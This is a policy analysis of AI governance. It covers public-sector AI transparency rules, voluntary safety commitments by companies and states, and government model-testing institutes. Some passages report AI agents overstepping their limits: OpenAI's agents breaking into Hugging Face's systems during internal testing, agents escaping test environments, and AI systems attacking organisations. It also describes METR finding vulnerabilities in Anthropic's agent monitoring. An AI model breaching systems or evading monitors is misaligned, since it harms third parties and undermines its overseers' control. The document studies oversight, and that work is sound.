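No statute backs the mandate. The government enforces it through spending controls, according to *Government Departments* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by Ian Murray, a technology minister. A team that wants money for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing a record. Liu credits similar budget pressure with making American agencies adopt the Cybersecurity Framework. The spending controls are a limited means of enforcement, though, because a team only has to promise a record before it receives the money, and a tool that needs no new money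 may never be subject to them.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many records there should be. Murray said in the same answer that no mandatory reporting system counts all the AI tools in use across government. Departments reportedly met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. But the target did not cover their associated public bodies or any tools the departments had failed to identify.

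Ministers have given different figures for the number of published records. In July 2025 one told Parliament that there were over 70, but in November Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, put the number at "over 36". He may have used an old count or included only some organisations.

Police forces are outside the mandate. In its *Response* to a freedom of information request, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explained that policing is operationally independent of government, and listed only two police records. Campaigners want legal duties instead. In September 2026, Open Rights Group's *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* described public bodies' adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable, and three MPs from different parties supported the group's demand for regulation.

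### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to regulating what agencies do. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the public service, issued it in 2019. Before a federal department uses software to make or support an administrative decision about someone, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system and its likely effects. The score places the system at one of four levels, and the department's duties increase with the level. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must also publish its assessment.

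A department's duties under the directive depend on the score, so publishing a description alone is not enough to comply. But the department answers the questionnaire about its own system, and lenient answers can reduce its duties, much as reclassification can in the United States.

In 2024, a register kept by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used, nearly all of them federal. Departments had published far fewer impact assessments, so the assessments covered little of the government's use of AI. The difference doesn't measure non-compliance, because the directive did not originally cover systems that predated April 2020, and many tools play no part in decisions about individuals.

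Many Australian federal agencies have nominally met a duty to publish information about how they make decisions while telling the public very little about automation. In October 2025 the country's information commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Freedom of information law already required them to publish information about their decision-making. All 23 had published something under that law, but only four disclosed that they used automated decision-making. Nine mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten did not mention it.

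Some of the 19 may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency can be authorized to automate decisions without doing so. But IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes one agency that stated it did not use AI without human oversight, although outside evidence showed that it calculated fees automatically. A simple fee calculator isn't necessarily AI, so an agency's statement about AI can be accurate and still leave people unaware that a computer made the decision.

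### Exemptions for defence and intelligence

Compliance records leave out some of the agencies whose use of AI could do the most harm. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. It encourages intelligence agencies to apply the minimum practices to their other high-impact uses but does not require them to. The Department of Defense does not have to list its individual uses in an inventory. Britain's transparency standard has a national security exemption, and Canada's directive originally excluded national security systems.

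Such exemptions can be a form of resistance. An agency that obtains one before a rule takes effect is never counted as noncompliant and, unlike an agency that breaks the rule, doesn't have to explain itself to auditors. But an exemption alone doesn't show that the agency resisted, because the officials who drafted the rule may have followed older legal definitions or agreed that secrecy was necessary.

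Officials have a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. A public list of intelligence tools could show an adversary what a country can detect and which systems to attack. In Britain, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard getting ready for adoption at scale* (2024) called the exemption "limited but necessary". Vought argues in his memorandum that other policies already govern national security systems, citing a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons as an example.

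These arguments support exemptions from publishing better than exemptions from testing. An intelligence agency can test a system, have an independent colleague review it and report the results to a cleared inspector without telling the public anything. Separate rules for the military and intelligence agencies may require similar precautions, but outsiders are much less able to check whether anyone follows them. Not all defence work needs the same secrecy. The Ministry of Defence was among 14 British public bodies that released transparency records in December 2024, according to MLex's *Algo transparency reports issued by UK government departments* (2024).

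## Records of voluntary commitments by companies and by states

The White House told federal agencies when and at which web address to publish their AI plans. It gave no such instructions to the companies that made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in 2023, so anyone who wanted to know whether the companies had kept their commitments had to search for evidence. Governments have since collected more commitments from companies and made several to each other, but they have seldom assigned anyone to check whether these are kept.

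### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They all made the same eight commitments:

1. Test models with internal and external red teams, meaning people who deliberately try to make a system do harm.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
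3. Protect model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who report security flaws.
5. Develop ways to mark or detect AI-generated sound and images.
6. Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and safety tests.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI on large social problems, such as climate change and cancer.

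The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released. A company whose next model equalled OpenAI's GPT-4 could therefore have argued that it had no obligations under them. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

The White House called the commitments "a critical step toward developing responsible AI" and said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the government created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

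Officials took one step towards binding rules in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their red-team results and how they protected their model weights. This turned parts of the first three promises into reporting duties. The duties ended when President Trump revoked the order, but the promises formally remained because nobody had withdrawn them.

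### What the companies could show

The researchers scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they drew from the wording of the eight commitments. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, came last with 13%, or four points. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Earlier signatories also tended to score higher, but this is nearly the same finding, because six of the seven July signatories were Forum members. Large developers with their own frontier models may have had more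 to report, whenever they signed.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. With three indicators per company, that average corresponds to eight points out of 48, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the zeros are weak evidence of poor security. Several signatories mostly didn't develop models, so a promise to guard weights didn't suit them well, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences in public.

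That problem affects most of the scores, because only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored badly. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that companies that made such public promises should be willing to show how they kept them. It seems fair to read a low score as a failure to account for a promise, not as proof that the company broke it.

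High scores can overstate compliance. Some indicators, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, are so vague that almost any activity could satisfy them. The automated part of the search also covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first commitments, so it could count earlier work such as the GPT-4 safety tests OpenAI published that March. The scores therefore can't show how much of this work companies did because of their commitments.

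The researchers recommended that governments write precise commitments, fit them to what each company does, and ask for evidence, for example in a public report six months later. None of this requires a statute. The Biden White House adopted some of these recommendations in 2024, in a separate set of commitments on image-based sexual abuse. Officials could have asked for a six-month report in 2023 with almost no effort, although a bad report would have put pressure on them to respond.

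### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Britain and South Korea set a deadline when they hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and the total later reached 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

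Twelve companies had published frameworks when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published versions before the Seoul summit, Google by only a few days, so at most nine companies wrote one because of the promise made there. This is still a better result than can be shown for the White House commitments. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline.

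The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' management of AI risk. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion:

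| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The signatories never agreed to match the nuclear industry, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that companies kept 18% of their promises. The criteria also follow an approach that SaferAI's own staff helped to develop, and the scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The last column is more useful for judging effort because it counts only practices that at least one competitor had already adopted. The gap is largest in governance, where companies can copy other industries and have less excuse to wait for new science.

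All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, although they had promised to do so. Many described their limits with words that nobody can measure, like "severe" or "acceptable". Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Several compared their risks with those of competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together. Some weakened their frameworks in later versions without clearly explaining why. A company could therefore publish its framework on time and still leave out much of what would have constrained it.

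The host governments' follow-up was mild. Britain's AI Safety Institute published an analysis of what the frameworks had in common but did not score them. The Paris summit was supposed to be the deadline, but governments only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits in their joint statement there, according to the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*. Britain, which had helped obtain the commitments, did not sign the statement.

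### Summit declarations, 2023 to 2025

The first of these summits took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together and keep meeting. None of them promised to pass a law or test a particular model by a particular date, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the declaration.

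The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* presents a plan for the two countries' AI safety institutes to work together as a continuation of the Bletchley summit. However, the ministers announced only an "intent to advance collaboration", so the statement adds a further promise to those made at Bletchley.

The 2025 Paris summit put more emphasis on investment and access to AI than on catastrophic risk. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) listed 58 countries, including China, as signatories of the final statement, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign, although the statement was not binding.

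The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against "excessive regulation" in his speech at the summit. TechCentral.ie's *AI Action Summit* reports that he also criticised cooperation with China and foreign rules that he thought threatened American companies. Britain cited its "national interest". A government spokesman, quoted in ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), added that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions" about national security.

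Vance feared too much regulation, while the British spokesman complained that the text was too vague. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, suspected that Britain mainly wanted to protect its relationship with the United States. There is no direct evidence for this, but Britain's later behaviour could help test it. If ministers meant what they said, they should have been willing to sign a text that said more about security, even if the United States did not.

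### The Council of Europe's convention

States can also make promises that become binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. By 11 February 2025 the convention had 13 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

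The convention requires its parties to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It could not take effect until five signatories had ratified it, including three members of the Council. It does not set technical standards for frontier models.

The convention has wide exceptions. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. It covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, but lets each state choose whether to address the risks from other companies by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking different measures. Governments therefore kept discretion over both their security services and most of the industry, much as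 they do through the exemptions in national rules for agencies.

Those exceptions help explain why the British government signed this treaty in September 2024 but refused to sign a summit statement with no legal force five months later. Ministers may care less about whether a text is binding than about what it would require them to change, and a treaty with enough exceptions can require very little. The American case is simpler, because President Biden's administration signed the treaty and President Trump's refused to sign the statement.

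### Competing declarations in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched a declaration proposing a global regulator for frontier AI under the UN. More than 20 countries signed, including Germany, Canada and Australia. France, Britain, the United States, China and India had not signed when ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) appeared a few days later. The article suggested that some of them might agree in principle but would rather lead an initiative than sign another country's.

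Later events support that guess fairly well. The British prime minister preferred to work through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, and has since proposed a "Manchester Compact". On 9 November, seven weeks after the Nordic declaration, President Emmanuel Macron hosted his own meeting and produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. This looks like credit claiming, although a leader might also want a new text because he thought the UN regulator proposed in the old one was unworkable.

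About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, in Paris and by video. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) and four civil-society groups (including SaferAI). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out the company Sakana AI. Canada had described the list as open and still being updated, which probably explains the added governments.

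The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. If the Dutch list is right, Britain signed a text about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control without the United States. That fits the reason Britain's spokesman gave in 2025, but it is weak confirmation because, by the time Britain signed, it had a different prime minister and AI systems had since attacked real organisations.

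The signatories made three groups of commitments:

- Evaluation: They would establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and create a shared public repository.
- Responsibility: Developers would disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. All signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.
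- Warning: They would share information about serious incidents, and governments would provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), governments were more cautious about their own duties than about those of developers. They committed to the whistleblower channels, but they only "recognize the need" for clear laws on liability for large-scale damage, and they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for incident reports would help. The declaration has no deadlines. The Élysée and Dutch versions include "verification" among the matters needing urgent results, but the version on the Canadian prime minister's site does not.

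*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the signatories had not agreed on shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked teeth. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that promises fail without regulators to follow them up, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did not seem to like regulators.

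Canada's case shows why follow-up can be awkward for a government. Shortly before Canada signed the declaration, Carney had announced a $1.6 billion public investment in Cohere, the Canadian developer that also signed and came last in SaferAI's assessment. An official who checked Cohere's promises strictly could reduce the value of that investment. Carney's government had also just made another voluntary agreement with AI companies, on data centres' noise, pollution, and water and electricity use.

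### Steps towards law, or substitutes for it

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to several that have counterparts in law:

| Promise | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish one. In the EU, companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must give one to the AI Office |
| Red-team models (White House) | The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk |
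| Protect model weights (White House) | The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the same models, and a Californian framework must cover the security of unreleased weights |
| Mark AI-generated content (White House) | The AI Act requires providers to mark it in a form that machines can detect |
| Use AI on large social problems (White House) | No equivalent duty in either law |

The voluntary commitments did not necessarily lead to the laws. The European Parliament adopted duties for what it called foundation models in its draft of the AI Act in June 2023, a month before the first White House commitments. The case for a link is stronger in California. Legislators there required companies to publish a type of document that leading developers had invented and others had promised to write, so nobody could plausibly claim that writing one was impossible.

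California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company that wrote that it "may consider" a pause has not broken that commitment if it continues without pausing. If the law mainly enforces what companies have chosen to write, cautious lawyers will advise them to write less. The EU's Code partly avoids this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

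The case that voluntary commitments substitute for regulation is stronger at the US federal level. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress had passed no frontier AI law, and the White House had obtained another set of commitments in its September 2026 accord. This fits pre-emption theory, but it fits Lyon's alternative equally well, because a divided Congress might have passed nothing anyway.

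South Korea and Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, can be roughly compared because they obtained the same promises from the same companies. South Korea's legislature passed a general AI law seven months after the summit, while Britain still had no binding law on frontier AI at the end of 2026. The promises evidently did not prevent legislation in South Korea or prompt it in Britain. Domestic politics could explain the whole difference, since the comparison covers only two countries and they differ in many other ways.

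The strongest clause of the Paris Call commits developers to comply strictly with whatever standards national authorities set or recognise. Where a government has no such standards, a company can keep that promise without doing anything new. The clause's value therefore depends on whether the governments whose ministers signed the Call set or recognise standards.

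## Testing bodies: legal powers, money and access

A government that has set no safety standards can still find out what a frontier model can do if the developer gives it access. Britain, the United States and Australia each have a public body for this work. At the end of 2026, none of the three bodies could force a developer to hand over a model or delay its release.

### How testing works without a legal duty

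Voluntary testing usually begins with a written agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before and after release. Haven (2024) noted in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the full agreement was not public. The announcement included no consequence for a company that ignored the results and did not define which results would call for action. Both companies later renegotiated their agreements, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, every major American frontier developer was then covered. The Commerce Department removed a description of the newest agreements from its website that month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

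The agreements can give testers more access than customers get. In its May announcement, CAISI said that developers frequently provide models that have reduced or no safeguards. A model with its usual safeguards may refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testers would learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

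Developers mostly decide how much time testers get, since the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are only a maximum. A test can also stop being useful sooner than planned. Experts at the British institute expected to use one series of cyberattack tests for several months, but TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50.

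The institute published that result in early December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released the model. It had tested a pre-release version without the public version's protections against cyberattacks, and OpenAI said the released model had stricter safeguards. Those safeguards may well have been adequate, but OpenAI made that judgment itself, and the public learned what the model could do without them only after it was on sale.

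American officials control publication more tightly. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Congress began asking why in August, AP reports. NIST still listed a new CAISI guide in November, on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. Such guidance is useful to developers, but it doesn't assess whether a particular model is dangerous.

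A company that declines a test faces no legal consequences. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, explained the missed test in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. Such publicity is about the strongest response available to a body that relies on voluntary access.

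### Three institutes compared

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI (United States) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision, no statute | Executive mandate, no statute | National AI Plan, no statute |
| Place in government | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
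| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of the British institute's | No figure found |
| Budget | Roughly $80–90 million a year before the October 2026 increase | About $15 million in 2026 | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Power to compel testing | None | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The British institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and dissolved the department. The institute then joined the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Documents from before July, such as the department's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, reflect the old arrangement.

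The British budget in the table is an estimate from two comparisons. AP says CAISI's $10 million appropriation is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer says British funding is almost six times CAISI's $15 million, which implies a little under $90 million.

The two American figures are also compatible. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund brings that year's total to $15 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. CAISI's 2026 funding is less than a fifth of that amount.

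Few officials defend this openly. In July 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, partly because the people it needs can earn much more at private companies. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* notes that the $10 million appropriation had not changed for three years. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI would need.

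Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million at the time. Both explanations could be true. Congress had not provided the money, despite support from both parties and the White House.

Britain went further on 24 October 2026, when the government announced an additional £120 million for its institute. The figure is new investment, not the institute's annual budget. Officials presented the spending as economic policy as well as protection, arguing in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the country would gain from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats. The announcement followed months of incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which fits Birkland's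 account of focusing events, but the timing alone doesn't show that the incidents led to the funding.

Companies also wanted government testing bodies to be better funded. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) records that the trade association had asked for more funding for the institute, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to support CAISI. A skilled government laboratory can find flaws that a developer missed, and it places little burden on the developer if it has no power to act on them. Industry support for testing budgets is therefore weak evidence that companies would accept mandatory testing.

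Australia's A$29.9 million for its AI Safety Institute is about A$7.5 million a year. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that the institute was due to receive only A$3.5 million in the financial year when senators questioned the responsible minister, Tim Ayres, about it. An opinion article, Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, argues that Britain's institute got to test Anthropic's Mythos because it had 16 times as much funding as Australia's, which did not get to test it. Funding probably helps, since developers have more to gain from testers who can find problems, but Britain did not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its larger budget.

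CAISI stretches its budget by working with private companies. Under a February 2025 research agreement, it and Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 models answered correctly about half the time, with the best reaching roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

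The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. These arrangements are sensible, but the first benchmark took 20 months to appear. CAISI needs Scale as a partner but has to watch for conflicts of interest, because Scale also sells testing services to the private sector.

### New names and new mandates

In February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. The government wanted it to focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work changed less than the new name suggests. Later that year, it also published research on political persuasion by AI and on people's emotional use of chatbots.

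The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and gave a more hostile explanation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the body's main role was more or less unchanged. It still evaluated models, made voluntary agreements and helped write voluntary standards.

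The mandate did come to emphasise competition with other countries more. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre to evaluate foreign models, look for hidden weaknesses in them, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five areas of focus, starting with the adoption of AI across the American economy. None of the five explicitly mentioned testing American models for dangerous capabilities, although CAISI was doing such testing at the time.

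The mandate also directs testers to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of human control over a model is not among the examples, but the wording does not exclude it. A tester who waits until a risk is easy to demonstrate may start too late, especially if the first demonstration happens on a third party's computers. The November guide on incidents suggests that CAISI's work widened again after AI agents broke out of their test environments.

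In October 2026, the centre's name changed to include "Super Intelligence", in line with a presidential directive to use that term throughout the executive branch. The change gave CAISI no new power over developers.

### Trust and compulsion

Defenders of voluntary access usually argue that testers need the developer's help as well as a copy of the model. Developers know where a model behaved oddly in training and which safeguards their own staff doubt, and a company under legal orders might not volunteer this information. De Zoete told the Commons committee that "trusted relationships" enabled his institute to test models that represented major jumps in capability, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Critics reply that a voluntary system fails when a company has a dangerous model scheduled for launch, because that company has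 the most reason to refuse access.

Neither argument quite covered what happened in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports. An American official explained that "they're American companies". A third party had therefore put British access in doubt, though there was no new British law that might have damaged trust and no clear evidence that a company was hiding something.

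In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the reversal. Relationships restored access within weeks, which counts in their favour, but the arrangement guarantees little. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

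Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. For models sold there, such a law would have given ministers a stronger position than relying on requests, at the risk that British users got some models late. It would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations, and it could not have bound the White House.

There is little direct evidence on whether compulsion damages cooperation, because none of these three institutes has had the power to compel. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that inspectors have legal rights of entry in American banking, nuclear power and meat production. Those industries operate under compulsory inspection, but their inspectors have established standards and rely less on the company to explain what they are looking at. Companies signed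 the American agreements of May 2026 a day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory review, which suggests that the threat of compulsion didn't prevent cooperation.

The argument from trust gives testers a stronger reason to keep good relations with developers than it gives legislatures to let developers refuse testing. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as access to the model without safeguards for a fixed number of weeks, and leave anything further to agreement. Some companies might then reduce their help to that minimum. That would be a loss, but the government would know it could test every model the law covered.

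### Keeping the tester apart from the regulator

The British parliamentary committee recommends giving enforcement powers to a body separate from the testing institute. One argument for this is that engineers may speak more freely to a tester who can't fine their employer. Another is that an institute that depends on companies for access would be reluctant to enforce rules against them. Australia's ministers proposed a similar division in November 2026, in which a new regulator would take technical advice from the existing institute, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

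Separating the tester from the regulator also has drawbacks. Developers will be less open with the tester if they expect it to pass everything they say to the regulator. But if the regulator can't see the evidence, it will need its own experts, and governments already struggle to hire enough of them for one body.

A tester's findings can have little effect when no regulator has to use them, as CAISI's experience shows. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the Commerce Department restricted access to the model in June 2026, but Transformer found that the evaluation had little influence on the decision. Britain's institute has no more legal power but is better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Such influence can disappear when staff change, whereas a statute could require a regulator to consider the tester's findings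 and publish its reasons for rejecting them.

CAISI also has conflicting roles. It serves as industry's main contact in government, tests industry's products, and opposes foreign rules on them, within the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would instead move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. The bill would also have CAISI license private auditors, which would bring testing and regulation closer together.

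### Evaluators inside the company

Testing before release misses harm that a model does while the developer is still using it internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. To address this, Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators would work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees doing the same work.

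The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

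In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would make such a promise easier to check:

- Evaluators should work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.
- The company should give a reason whenever it denies a request for information.
- It should be able to remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators should say when a removal affects their conclusions.
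- Serious concerns should go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if these fail to resolve them.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) worry that embedding evaluators in companies will make evaluation on the company's terms seem normal. They point to tensions that had already arisen over publication, and warn that a practice relying on the goodwill of a few companies is open to capture. The limits on the OpenAI investigation support their concern. But outside testers also depend on companies' goodwill and see less, so the objection is stronger against voluntary embedding than against embedding itself.

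### Private verifiers

Governments that can't hire enough testers could license private ones. An independent verification organisation, as usually proposed, is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that promote independent evaluation, argue that such a body's findings should apply only to the version and use it examined. Approval of a model as an email assistant, for example, would not cover using it to choose job applicants.

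Developers often choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and one that upsets a client may lose access as well as income. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want to separate the party that pays from the party that evaluates. They also report that developers have limited outside evaluators' access and given them too little time to reach confident conclusions. A licence alone would not remove the conflict of interest or secure enough access and time.

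American states have so far found it easier to recognise verifiers than to make developers use them. A California law passed in September 2026 lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise and independence, but it does not require developers to obtain an evaluation. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five organisations, and Virginia has asked a commission to study the idea. Officials can present all of these as action on AI safety without imposing a duty that a large company would resist, as Mayhew's account of credit claiming would predict.

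Illinois went further in July 2026, requiring large frontier developers there to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check that they comply with the state's requirements, including those on the safety frameworks they publish, though this does not necessarily involve new tests of the model. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment by a licensed verifier every six months. The Great American AI Act, as drafted, would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but let them ignore its recommendations.

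## The United States federal government: voluntary in law, pressed in practice

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so federal policy on it has come almost entirely from two presidents and their appointees. President Biden imposed a duty on developers under an old statute about industrial production. President Trump's officials have relied on invitations, export controls and the government's importance as a customer.

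### A reporting duty that lasted under fifteen months

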